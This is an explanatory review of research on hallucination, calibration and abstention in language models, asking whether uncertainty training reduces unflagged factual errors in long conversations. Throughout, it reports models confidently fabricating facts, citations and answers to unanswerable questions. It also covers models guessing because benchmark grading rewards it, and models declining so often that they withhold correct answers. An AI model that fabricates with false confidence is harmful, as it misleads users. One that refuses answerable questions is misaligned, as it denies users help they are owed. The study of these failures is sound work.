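# Whether models trained to say they are uncertain make fewer silent factual errors in long conversations

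## What is a silent factual error, and what can admitting uncertainty change?

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting one fragment of text after another, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people use them to look up facts, often over conversations of many turns. A turn is one user message and the model's reply. The context is all the text available to the model when it replies, including earlier turns and documents. The model's prose stays fluent whether or not its facts are right. Researchers call a model's plausible falsehoods hallucinations, though *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, limits the word to false answers that the model gives confidently.

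An answer such as "perhaps 1859, but I am not sure" gives the reader a reason to check the date, which a bare "1859" usually does not. Several research groups have trained models to admit doubt, mostly with single questions and short prompts. No published study appears to measure whether this training reduces silent errors late in a long conversation, so the answer has to come from evidence about the separate steps in between.

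### Terms

Suppose a user asks when the Suez Canal opened. The answer is 1869. Digging began in 1859, which makes 1859 an easy mistake.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Silent error | A false factual statement with no hedge, low stated confidence or other warning | "The canal opened in 1859." |
| Flagged error | A false factual statement that the model marked as uncertain | "I think it opened in 1859, but check the date." |
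| Hedge | Words of doubt attached to a claim | "possibly", "I am not sure" |
| Abstention | Declining to answer for lack of knowledge or information | "I don't know when it opened." |
| Stated confidence | The probability of being right that the model writes next to its answer | "1859 (confidence: 40%)" |
| Internal confidence | An estimate of correctness from token probabilities, repeated samples or hidden states, not from the model's words | Of 20 replies to the same question, 9 give 1859 |
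| Coverage | The share of questions that the model answers and does not decline | 30 abstentions in 100 questions: coverage is 70% |

(Tokens are the fragments in which a model reads and writes text. Hidden states are the numbers its network computes along the way.)

The line between silent and flagged errors is less sharp than the table suggests, because someone has to decide how low a stated confidence must be to count as a warning. Readers would clearly take 40% as a warning, but not 95%. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) asked models for a best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Models from different families gave high scores to wrong answers, so attaching a score does not by itself flag an error. When the models declined to answer, the score was almost always near zero, which added nothing to the refusal.

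A model's internal confidence can indicate an error that its wording does not. Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, compared the two in Meta's Llama 2 models, which are now old. They measured uncertainty in the wording by counting the hedges in each reply. One of their internal measures was the negative log-likelihood, −Σ log p(token | prompt and earlier tokens), which grows as the model assigns lower probability to the tokens it wrote. Another was semantic entropy, which is found by sampling several replies, grouping them by meaning and measuring how widely they spread across the groups. They scored each measure by the chance that it rates a randomly picked wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly picked right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the models tuned on human ratings, semantic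 entropy averaged 0.69 and hedge counts 0.53. Hedge counts were more useful for detecting unanswerable questions, and picked out about half of them. For ordinary mistakes, though, the models' computations contained some sign of error that their wording didn't convey, and uncertainty training tries to close this gap.

A model is calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. For example, a model might give half its answers with 90% confidence and get 70% of them right, and give the other half with 60% confidence and get 60% of them right. Its ECE would be (20 + 0)/2 = 10 percentage points. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, which is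 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, the squared difference is 0.81 for a wrong answer and 0.01 for a right one.

Neither number is a count of silent errors, and a model can have a low ECE without helping the reader find its wrong answers. For example, two invented models both get 65 of 100 answers right. Model A writes "65%" beside every answer. Model B writes "90%" beside fifty answers, of which 45 are right, and "40%" beside the other fifty, of which 20 are right. Both have an ECE of zero, but the reader can use only Model B's numbers to decide which answers to check. The Brier score, where lower is better, does distinguish them, at about 0.23 for A and 0.17 for B. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. If a model writes 0% beside every answer, its calibration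 error is zero when all the answers are wrong and the largest possible when they are all right.

### The arithmetic of silent errors

What matters to the reader of a long conversation is a count, and the count obeys a simple identity:

silent errors = wrong answers × share of wrong answers left unflagged

Suppose that early in a conversation a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong, and flags half of those as uncertain, which leaves 10 silent errors. Late in the conversation it gets 35 of 100 wrong and flags 40% of them, which leaves 35 × 0.6 = 21. Silent errors have more than doubled, although neither the number of wrong answers nor the share left unflagged has doubled. If the model still flagged half of its 35 errors, 17.5 would be silent, and if it flagged 40% of only 20 errors, 12 would be. To get back to 10 silent errors, it would need to flag about 71% of the 35. The example assumes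 that the model gets more facts wrong as the conversation grows, and whether real models do would have to be measured. If they do, a training method can improve a model's hedging at every conversation length and still leave more silent errors at turn 50 than at turn 1.

Abstention enters through the number of wrong answers, since a question that the model declines cannot produce one. Written out in full:

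silent errors = questions × coverage × error rate among answered questions × unflagged share

Training a model to admit doubt can reduce the share of questions it answers or the share of its errors that it leaves unflagged. This training doesn't add knowledge, but a model that declines the questions it is most likely to get wrong will also have a lower error rate on the rest.

By this identity, a model that attaches "I may be wrong" to every sentence has no silent errors, but its hedges don't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones. In the late conversation above, if all 100 answers are hedged, a hedged answer is wrong 35% of the time, the same as the overall error rate. Suppose instead that the model hedges 14 of its 35 wrong answers and only 5 of its 65 right ones. Now a hedged answer is wrong 74% of the time (14 of 19) and an unhedged one 26% (21 of 81). These hedges help the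 reader decide which answers to check, even though 21 silent errors remain. Anyone counting silent errors should therefore also count the right answers that are hedged.

Abstention has the same problem, and real data show the trade-off. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) let a model answer or decline each question, then made it guess wherever it had declined, to see what each abstention had withheld. They add the share of would-be wrong answers that the model withheld to the share of would-be right answers that it gave, then subtract 1. The resulting score is 1 for perfect targeting and 0 for a model that declines at random or declines everything. On PopQA, a question set that leans towards obscure facts, GPT-5 mini without special instructions answered 97% of the questions and got 53% of those wrong. When the prompt told it to reply "I don't know" if uncertain, the error rate among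 its answers fell to 22%, but it answered only 29% of the questions. Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell from about 52 to about 6, and right answers from about 45 to about 23. The model withheld more than half of the answers it would have got right. Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta, answered only 0.2% of the questions under the same instruction, so it made almost no silent errors but was useless. These are effects of a prompt, not of training, but training can also make a model decline too often.

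### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of why a model writes a date with no caveat when it could write "I don't know". It is a preprint by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, and its revised version is the 2026 paper on accuracy, published in *Nature*. The preprint separately explains why models produce falsehoods and why they still state them without a warning after later training.

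The falsehoods begin in pretraining, when a model learns to predict text from a huge corpus. A model can learn to avoid misspellings because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern will supply a birthday that the corpus never gives. The model still learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like. Kalai and colleagues compare writing with the simpler task of sorting statements into valid ones and errors, and prove that the rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate on the sorting task. For facts without a pattern, they show that the rate of false output is at least about the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appear just once in the corpus, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much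 the sample had missed.

The bound holds even if the corpus contains no errors. It assumes that the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the corpus. This is a kind of calibration, but it applies to whole texts, not to the percentages a model writes beside its answers. The bound also describes the model before any later training, which could teach it to withhold answers.

Kalai and colleagues argue that the way models are graded discourages them from admitting uncertainty. Developers compare their models on standard tests, called benchmarks, and most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than "I don't know". Even a guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Of ten influential benchmarks the researchers reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The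 tenth, WildBench, might still score it below a passable answer that contains factual errors. Santosh Vempala, a co-author, told IBM Think that changing pretraining to penalize "I don't know" less could have undesirable effects, since nobody fully understands why next-word prediction works as well as it does.

What Kalai and colleagues propose is a penalty for wrong answers, with the size of the penalty written into the question. The size fixes how sure a model should be before it answers. Give 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −t/(1−t) for a wrong one, where t lies between 0 and 1. Let p be the chance that the model's best answer is right. Answering earns, on average,

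p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

and this beats the 0 points for abstaining when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. Multiply out, cancel the term pt that stands on both sides, and what remains is p > t. A model should answer only if its chance of being right exceeds t. For t = 0.5 a wrong answer costs 1 point, for t = 0.75 it costs 3 and for t = 0.9 it costs 9. (The 2025 preprint prints 2 for t = 0.75; the *Nature* version has the right figure.) At t = 0 the penalty vanishes and we are back with ordinary grading, under which any guess is worth making.

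The rule depends on the model estimating p accurately. Suppose a model puts p at 0.9 for a batch of answers, but only 60% of them are right. With t = 0.75, it will answer them all and lose an average of 0.6 points per question, whereas abstaining would have scored zero. Something like this happened in February 2026, when Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with explicit penalties for wrong answers. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, the score a program would get by replying "I don't know" to every question.

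In the same experiment, the researchers had each model answer a question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. With no penalty mentioned in the prompt, this cut GPT-5's wrong answers from about 44% to about 14% and its right answers from 49% to 42%. Most people looking up a fact would prefer the cautious version, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers ranks it lower.

The algebra is correct, and the incentive is real. But using them to explain how actual models behave depends on the assumption that developers choose data and methods with the scores in mind. Kalai and colleagues did not train otherwise identical models under different grading schemes and compare them.

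### Similar accuracy, very different error rates

The questions in that experiment came from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short questions that each have a single indisputable answer and were chosen to be hard for GPT-4. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced the benchmark, which grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI uses it to compare o4-mini, a small model from early 2025, with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini. The figures originally come from OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document for that release.

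| SimpleQA, no web access | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Abstentions | 52% | 1% |
| Right answers | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong answers | 26% | 75% |

The older model, o4-mini, scores two points higher on accuracy than the newer model but gives almost three times as many wrong answers. Of the questions each model attempted, the newer model answered about 46% correctly and o4-mini about 24%. *HalluLens* (2025), a collection of hallucination tests, lists this measure for SimpleQA as "correct given attempted".

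Kalai and colleagues repeated the comparison and got a similar result, with 20.8% wrong answers for GPT-5-mini, the newer model, and 76.8% for o4-mini. They then added a sentence to the prompt telling both models that errors carried no penalty and that they should make their best guess. GPT-5-mini's abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its wrong answers rose to 76.7%, against 79.3% for o4-mini. So the two models know about equally much, and nearly all of the original gap in errors came from GPT-5-mini's greater willingness to decline to answer.

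GPT-5-mini also abstained mostly on questions it would have got wrong. When it had to guess, its right answers rose by about 6 points and its wrong answers by about 56, so it would have got roughly one in ten of the declined questions right. For most purposes, avoiding that many wrong answers is worth losing the right ones, though those 6 points are about a quarter of all the right answers it could give.

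SimpleQA does not separate wrong answers that carry a warning from those that don't, so the 26% and 75% figures are upper limits on silent errors. The two models also differ in much besides their readiness to decline, so we can't attribute the difference in their results to any particular training method. Each question is asked with no conversation before it. The evidence supports only the claim that, on single questions, a model that declines more often can give far fewer wrong answers without knowing more.

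### Facts from training and facts from the conversation

Without web search, a model must answer SimpleQA's questions by recalling facts from training. A long conversation also brings in facts that the user or a document stated earlier. For example, a user writes in turn 3 that the budget for a trip is $4,000, and in turn 40 the model drafts an itinerary for $5,000. Kalai and colleagues note that older literature makes a similar distinction between "extrinsic" hallucinations, which contradict the training data or the outside world, and "intrinsic" ones, which contradict the prompt.

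We have no reason to expect the two sorts of error to grow at the same pace. A model that never learned a birthday lacks it at turn 1 as well as at turn 40, so a longer conversation can only worsen recall indirectly. The budget, however, is in the context, and the model has to find it among more and more text.

The right way to admit doubt also differs. "I don't know" is a good reply about a birthday the model never learned. The same reply about the budget is better than "$5,000" but still a failure, because the context contained the answer. When the context doesn't contain the answer, the only right reply is to decline. If a user asks for the deadline in a contract that sets none and the model replies "30 June", it has fabricated an answer. The fabrication rate is the share of such questions to which a model fabricates an answer, so 3 fabrications in 10 questions make a rate of 30%. A model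 can learn when to distrust its memory without learning how to handle questions about the context, and a test of recall doesn't measure that second skill.

A reply can be faithful to the conversation and still be wrong about the world. If a model writes that the Suez Canal opened in 1859, when it opened in 1869, the wrong date becomes part of the context, and a later reply that repeats it is consistent with what came before. If the model hedged the date in turn 2 and repeats it without the hedge in turn 30, a flagged error has become a silent one, although the model has made no new mistake about the canal.

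## Do models get more facts wrong as a conversation grows?

A conversation can grow in turns or in tokens. Someone who uploads a 300-page contract and asks one question puts well over 100,000 tokens into a single turn, while forty turns of small talk may come to a few thousand. Researchers have mostly studied these two kinds of length separately. Multi-turn benchmarks stop at three or five turns and have short histories, and studies of very long contexts give the model many documents but no conversation. Neither kind of test covers a long working conversation with many turns and many tokens.

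### Three turns with citations

In *HALLUHARD*, a benchmark from early 2026 (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), errors rise from turn to turn in three of four subject areas. The benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. After each of the first two answers, a separate language model acting as the user reads the conversation so far and writes a natural follow-up question, so each conversation has three turns. To limit the cost, the researchers ran 100 questions in each of the first three areas and all 200 in coding.

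In law, research and medicine, every prompt includes an instruction to cite a source for factual claims, so that a judge can check them. The judge is a pipeline of language models and web searches. It extracts the cited claims from a reply, and the researchers sample five of them. The judge then searches for each claim's source, in up to five rounds, and opens the full text, including PDFs. It checks whether the source exists as cited and supports the claim. A claim that fails either test is a hallucination, and the hallucination rate is the share of checked claims that fail.

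Reading the full text of a source catches errors that a search snippet would miss. One model wrote that SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions, covers "time-sensitive knowledge". The paper it cited exists, but it describes questions whose answers do not change over time. On about 120 claims, the judge agreed with the consensus of two human annotators 97% of the time about whether the source was real and 88% of the time about whether it supported the claim. The annotators agreed with each other about 93% of the time on whether the source supported the claim. Coding replies rarely cite anything, so the judge instead checks them for packages, functions and installation commands that don't exist, and marks the whole reply as hallucinated if it finds one.

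Over the three turns, the hallucination rate rose in law, research and medicine but fell in coding. Fan and colleagues attribute the fall to the questions: a coding conversation tends to start with a request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to invent code. But if changes in the questions can lower the error rate in coding, they could also raise it in other fields. In the legal conversations, the simulated user is instructed to ask specific follow-ups about precedents, cases or principles, and a specific question about case law may be harder than the opening one. HalluHard does not use the same question at turn 1 and turn 3, so it can't separate the effect of the conversation from the effect of harder questions.

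Hallucination rates are high overall, and web search lowers them but leaves them well above zero. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims, or of hallucinated replies for coding, averaged over the three turns.

| Area | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with web search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
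| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Coding | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search makes models much less likely to invent sources. On the research questions, it cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0% for Opus 4.5 and from 28.1% to 6.4% for GPT-5.2. Models have more trouble reporting a source's content accurately. Even with search, more than half of GPT-5.2's claims went beyond what the cited paper supports, partly because models often cannot open the PDFs they find. In law, search didn't help GPT-5.2.

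HalluHard comes fairly close to counting silent errors. Its extraction step has instructions to skip hedges and expressions of uncertainty, and its judge records a statement of doubt about a source as an abstention, not a hallucination. The resulting rate covers mostly unhedged claims, but it counts more than false ones, because the judge also fails a claim when the source supports only part of it or when a detail of the citation is wrong. For example, it rejected one reference for giving an article's last page as 644 instead of 645. The rate also leaves out hedged claims entirely, so it can't show whether models hedge less at turn 3 than at turn 1.

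### The same question with and without a conversation

In *KnowMT-Bench*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoid the problem of changing questions by asking each question twice, once alone and once at the end of a conversation. They use 801 questions on finance, law and medicine, each with a reference answer split into separate facts. In the conversational setting, the model first answers one to four lead-in questions that annotators reviewed and rewrote, so any earlier errors stay in its history. Each reply is limited to 1,024 tokens, so even a five-turn conversation puts at most about 4,000 tokens of the model's own text before the final question.

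One language model splits the final answer into single statements, and another labels each statement as supported by the reference answer, contradicted by it or neither. The main score, factual F1, is 2pr/(p + r), where p is the share of the answer's statements that the reference supports and r is the share of the reference facts that the answer covers. The table shows four of the 13 models, giving the percentage for the question alone, then the percentage after a conversation.

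| Model | Factual F1 | Statements that contradict the reference | Reference facts that the answer contradicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 28.2 → 27.9 | 3.4 → 3.3 | 7.7 → 8.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.4 → 22.1 | 3.3 → 4.8 | 11.3 → 12.9 |
| GPT-4o | 29.0 → 28.1 | 3.5 → 3.6 | 7.0 → 7.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24.3 → 19.5 | 3.9 → 4.0 | 9.6 → 10.2 |

Factual F1 fell in 12 of the 13 models, and in nine of them the fall was statistically significant. The components of the score suggest a cause other than more wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3, for example, had one of the largest falls, but it covered as many of the reference facts after a conversation as before (49%), and the share of its statements that contradicted the reference barely changed. The share that the reference supports fell from 21% to 16%. Its answers had grown longer, and the reference answers, which average about 95 tokens, don't cover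 most of the extra material.

Contradictions increased slightly. They rose in eight models and fell in five as a share of the model's statements. They rose in 12 of 13 models as a share of the reference facts, typically by about one percentage point. Since a reference answer has five or six facts, that is very roughly one more contradicted fact in every 17 answers. A score that combines the two shares rose significantly in only three models. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest model in the comparison, had almost the same combined score in both settings.

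Contradiction rates are 3% to 5% in KnowMT-Bench, while hallucination rates are 30% to 85% in HalluHard. Most of this gap probably comes from what each benchmark counts as an error. HalluHard counts some true statements with faulty citations, while KnowMT-Bench misses false statements that its reference answers don't mention. After a conversation, the reference answers neither supported nor contradicted about 80% of DeepSeek-V3's statements, and the benchmark doesn't check those statements against anything else. If many of them are false, the true rise in errors is larger than the scores suggest. KnowMT-Bench also has no separate category for hedged statements, so its scores don't separate silent errors from those the model flagged as uncertain.

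Chen and colleagues then tested whether the number of turns or the amount of text was responsible. They varied the number of turns, and separately the number of tokens, in the history that Qwen-2.5-7B (a small open model from Alibaba) had before the final question. As the history grew, factual F1 dropped slightly and the answers got wordier, but the hallucination score showed no clear relation to the history's length.

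In another experiment, the researchers removed the turn structure by pasting the earlier questions and replies into one long prompt with the final question. This version had the highest factual F1, above even the question asked alone, but it also produced more contradictions. They attribute the difference to the chat format, which they say makes a model more cautious and more verbose. Dividing the same text into turns seems to have reduced errors, so if conversations make models less accurate, the turn structure is probably not the cause, at least over the first five turns.

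### From 32,000 to 200,000 tokens

Current models accept far more than four thousand tokens. For much longer contexts, the largest body of evidence concerns facts that the context does not contain. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested 35 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) on collections of documents of about 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens. The study used 172 billion tokens over more than 4,000 runs.

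The method behind it is RIKER (Retrieval Intelligence and Knowledge Extraction Rating), which Roig (2025) introduced in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. RIKER generates documents from known answers, whereas most document benchmarks use real documents and paid annotators who write down the right answers. A program fills a database with invented people, properties and companies and the relations between them, then uses templates to turn it into leases, sales reports and staff evaluations. The same sales agent can close a lease in one document and receive an evaluation in another. Because the database records everything in the documents, it can also be used to determine what they don't contain, and a program can score replies against it without a human or language model as judge.

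RIKER measures fabrication with two kinds of question. Some are about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, but whose name comes from the same pool as the names that do. Others are about a detail missing from one document, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The only correct answers are "Unknown" and "N/A" or their equivalents.

The abstract of the 2026 study gives the lowest fabrication rate of any model as 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, 3.19% at 128,000 and over 10% at 200,000. But only 26 of the 35 models were tested at 128,000 tokens and only 11 at 200,000, and those 11 did not include GLM 4.5, the best model at the two shorter lengths. Following the same 11 models throughout is fairer, so the table gives fabrication rates in percent for some of them, along with the median of all 11, calculated from the study's figures.

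| Model | 32K tokens | 128K tokens | 200K tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0 | 8.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3 | 29.8 | 26.0 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.8 | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3 | 10.4 | 46.7 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.0 | 13.8 | 69.5 |
| Median of the 11 models | 23.3 | 22.1 | 41.0 |

All 11 models fabricated more at 200,000 tokens than at 32,000, though Qwen3 4B did so by less than one point. The median hardly changed between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, where 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths got worse and seven got better. Most of the increase came after 128,000 tokens, and its size varied widely between models. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next 80B were about equally reliable at 32,000 tokens, and both were among the best models. At 200,000, GLM 4.6 invented answers to more than two thirds of the unanswerable questions, while Qwen3 Next 80B got about three points worse.

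These figures are favourable because Roig ran each model at four temperatures (the setting that controls how randomly it picks each token), and they come from the temperature that produced the fewest fabrications. Small samples can also mislead, and the 2025 study had only about 11 such questions at the shortest length. In that study, Qwen3 Next 80B fabricated answers to 41% of these questions at 32,000 tokens and under 10% at 128,000. This apparent improvement disappeared in the later study, which used many more questions.

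RIKER does not count hedges separately. Its questions prescribe the form of the reply, for instance "Reply with only the number", which leaves no room for a hedge. This is partly why nearly every fabricated answer in the test is a silent error. In a free conversation, the same model might have written "I can't find a pet deposit, though $500 would be typical."

At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B and GLM 4.5 Air correctly answered 90% and 91% of questions about facts contained in a single document, but Llama fabricated answers to 50% of the unanswerable questions and GLM 4.5 Air to only 3%. Even the Llama 3.1 model with 405 billion parameters fabricated answers to 27%. Roig infers that resistance to fabrication comes from training rather than size. That is plausible, but the study compares finished models and has no information on how their developers trained them. It also shows that a model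 can resist fabrication at 32,000 tokens but no longer do so at 200,000.

### A long-context test with no fabrication at all

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reports the opposite result. It tests five models on the Book of Veyra, an invented encyclopedia of 8,780 solar systems, guilds and creatures. The contexts range from 2,000 tokens to 512,000 for models that accept that many. In 5,760 questions about facts the text never states, no model fabricated an answer. Luck cannot account for this, since even the 1.19% rate of Roig's best model would produce about 69 fabrications.

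Better models might explain some of the difference. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash are newer than anything in Roig's study, and neither has publicly released weights. But the five models also include two Qwen models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, run with reasoning switched off. In Roig's study, Qwen3 models of about that size fabricated at rates between 21% and 40% at the shortest length. Unless the Qwen models improved enormously between the two studies, the questions must differ.

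The difference may come from how the two collections were built. In RIKER, some leases have a pet clause and others don't, so a model looking for a deposit that is missing from one lease will find real deposits in neighbouring documents and may report one of those. In the Book of Veyra, every entity of a given type has the same list of attributes, so nothing corresponds to the lease without a pet clause, and a question about something absent probably stands out more. RIKER also requires answers in a fixed form, which may push a model towards giving one. Fan and colleagues found a related pattern in a side experiment with short questions, where models declined more often on invented artworks and papers than on obscure real ones. Neither Roig nor Eliav tested the same models on both sets of questions, which would be needed to settle the matter.

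Eliav's models recalled facts almost perfectly up to somewhere between 64,000 and 128,000 tokens, and then got much worse. Near a model's context limit, outright refusals to answer rose from 0% to between 79% and 90%. This collapse in coverage, one of the terms in the identity for silent errors, would by itself keep fabrication low near the limit. It can't explain the zero fabrication at shorter lengths, where the models were still answering.

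The two studies together show that a model can have a long context without inventing facts. How often it invents them depends heavily on the model and on how closely the missing fact resembles facts that are present. In real conversations, the resemblance is often close. For example, someone who has discussed three job offers with a chatbot may ask about the notice period in the second, when only the first and third mention one.

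### Why errors might accumulate

There is good evidence for one proposed cause, which is that models overlook information when there is a lot of it. Eliav's review of earlier work cites a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which six families of models found facts near the beginning and end of a context more reliably than facts in the middle. It also cites Hong and colleagues (2025), who tested 18 models and found none that retrieved reliably over the whole length its developer advertised. In Roig's 2026 study, Qwen3 Coder 480B got 93% of single-document questions right at 32,000 tokens and 82% at 200,000. On questions that require combining several documents, such as counting one landlord's leases, its accuracy fell from 93% to 61% over the same range. Accuracy also depends on format. In Eliav's experiments, one model's accuracy at 128,000 tokens varied by 48 percentage points depending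 on whether the same facts came as a table, a list, plain lines or prose.

A model that overlooks a fact can still say that it didn't find the fact, which isn't a silent error. RIKER's accuracy score counts both that reply and a wrong number as failures, so the fall from 93% to 82% doesn't show how many more false statements the model made. The refusals in Eliav's results suggest that some models fail mostly by declining to answer when they are near their context limit.

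*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban et al., 2025) proposes that when a user reveals a task over several turns, the model guesses the missing details too early and then sticks to its guesses. For example, a user might ask for help with a tax form, mention two turns later that they live abroad, and still get advice that assumes they don't. KnowMT-Bench can't test this idea because its final questions are complete without the earlier conversation. If early guessing matters in practice, KnowMT-Bench understates how much conversation reduces accuracy.

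Fan and colleagues favour a third explanation, that models build on their own earlier mistakes, and link it to what Sinha and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning. For example, a false citation from turn 1 is still in the context when the model writes turn 2. As evidence, Fan and colleagues counted how many of the wrong references in the first reply to a research question reappeared in a later reply. For seven models, the share ranged from 3.7% to 20.5%. GPT-5.2 without thinking repeated 34 of 166, and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256.

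Most of those numbers are small for a leading explanation. A count of repeated references misses cases where an old mistake leads to a new one, but it also includes cases where the model would have produced the same wrong reference from memory without having seen it in the conversation. To find out whether earlier errors cause later ones, researchers have to deliberately put errors into the conversation.

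Chen and colleagues tested how the previous turn affects GPT-4o's factual accuracy. They picked 85 questions that the model answered well when asked alone, with a factual F1 of at least 60% and no contradictions, and varied only the content of the turn before. That turn contained correct but unrelated information, an unrelated error, or an error related to the final question. Factual F1 fell and contradictions rose in that order, and the related error had by far the largest effect. Because the researchers had selected questions with no contradictions, almost any change to the prompt would have produced a few, but this does not explain why a related error was so much worse than an unrelated one.

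The reverse experiment gave a consistent result. For 100 finance questions, the researchers replaced Qwen-2.5-7B's earlier replies with answers that people had written and checked against evidence. The model then did better on the final question than it did with its own history or with no history. Some of this gain may have come from facts in the corrected replies that helped answer the final question. When GPT-4o received histories written by the weaker Qwen model, it contradicted the reference answers more often. The link was weaker in conversations the researchers had not altered, where the quality of a model's earlier replies correlated with the quality of its last one at r = 0.36 for factual F1 and r = 0.25 for contradictions.

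Of the three explanations, this one has the best experimental support and matters most for uncertainty training. If a mistake at turn 2 causes mistakes at turn 5, then a hedge or an abstention at turn 2 could prevent later errors as well as flag the current one. A hedge would prevent them only if the model treats "possibly 1859" in its history differently from "1859", which Chen and colleagues did not test because they planted no hedged errors. An abstention is more likely to work, since it leaves no false statement in the history to build on.

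Some remedies work without any training. Chen and colleagues had Qwen-2.5-7B look up documents before every reply, which raised its factual F1 in conversations from 17.7% to 41.0% and cut its hallucination score from 3.8% to 2.0%. It searched the reference documents for the questions, so searching the open web would probably help less. They also had the larger Qwen-2.5-32B pick out the useful parts of its conversation history before answering and use only those. This raised factual F1 from 22.1% to 24.1% but barely changed the hallucination score, which went from 3.1% to 3.2%.

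Having Qwen-2.5-32B review and revise its own answers made it more cautious. Its hallucination score fell from 3.1% to 2.9%, but its factual F1 also fell, from 22.1% to 19.8%. Telling the model to rely mainly on its own knowledge and treat the conversation only as background changed each score by less than 0.2 points.

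## Does stated confidence stay accurate over many turns?

A late error does less harm if the model marks it as doubtful, and whether it does so is the second factor in the count of silent errors. Experiments don't show that stated confidence generally rises as a conversation grows and the context fills with the model's own assertions. It rises in some conversations, falls in others and often hardly changes. But it does respond to things that have little to do with whether an answer is right, such as how the user words a request to repeat it.

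The experiments below use released models with no further uncertainty training. They measure calibration, changes in confidence, or abstention. None counts flagged and unflagged errors at each turn, so they provide only indirect evidence on silent errors.

### Guessing from clues

*Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses guessing games in which one language model gives a new clue about a secret object or city each turn, and a second model guesses what it is. In one game, the clues were that the city is in Asia, inland, tropical and in Southeast Asia. The answer was Bogor in Indonesia, but Chiang Mai in Thailand also fits those clues.

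The researchers kept only games that ended in a correct guess with no other candidate left. This gave them 226 objects and 223 cities, with an average of seven or eight turns per game. They then showed the fixed transcripts, one turn at a time, to four open models from 2024, two sizes each of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. At every turn, each model gave its best guess and its confidence from 0 to 100.

Because games differ in length, the researchers compare turns by how much of the game has passed. Turn i of a game with L turns has the position i/L, so turn 3 of 6 and turn 4 of 8 both count as 0.5. They sort all guesses into B groups by position and compute a length-adjusted calibration error:

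InfoECE = (1/B) × Σ |accuracy in group b − average confidence in group b|

Suppose a model averages 10% accuracy and 80% stated confidence in the first half of each game, then 40% accuracy and 90% confidence in the second half. Its InfoECE is (70 + 50)/2 = 60 points. InfoECE groups answers by their position in the game, whereas ordinary calibration error groups them by confidence, so InfoECE can't show whether the wrong guesses in a group had lower confidence than the right ones.

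| Model | Objects: right guesses (%) | Objects: InfoECE of stated confidence | Cities: right guesses (%) | Cities: InfoECE of stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 68 | 15 | 75 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 34 | 60 | 19 | 66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 25 | 58 | 13 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 32 | 48 | 16 | 67 |

These errors are very large. For Llama 3.1 8B on cities, they imply an average stated confidence close to 90% when only 15% of the guesses were right. The study also includes two sets of quiz questions in which each question has a single answer from the start and later clues make it easier to find. InfoECE was somewhat lower on these sets, between 39 and 59.

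Asking the model a different question can give a much more accurate measure of its confidence. The researchers asked whether the clues so far were enough to single out its answer, made it choose between A (yes) and B (no), and took the probability it assigned to A. They call this form of internal confidence P(Sufficient). It cut InfoECE from 66 to 5 for Llama 3.1 70B on cities, but only from 48 to 46 for Qwen2.5 72B on objects.

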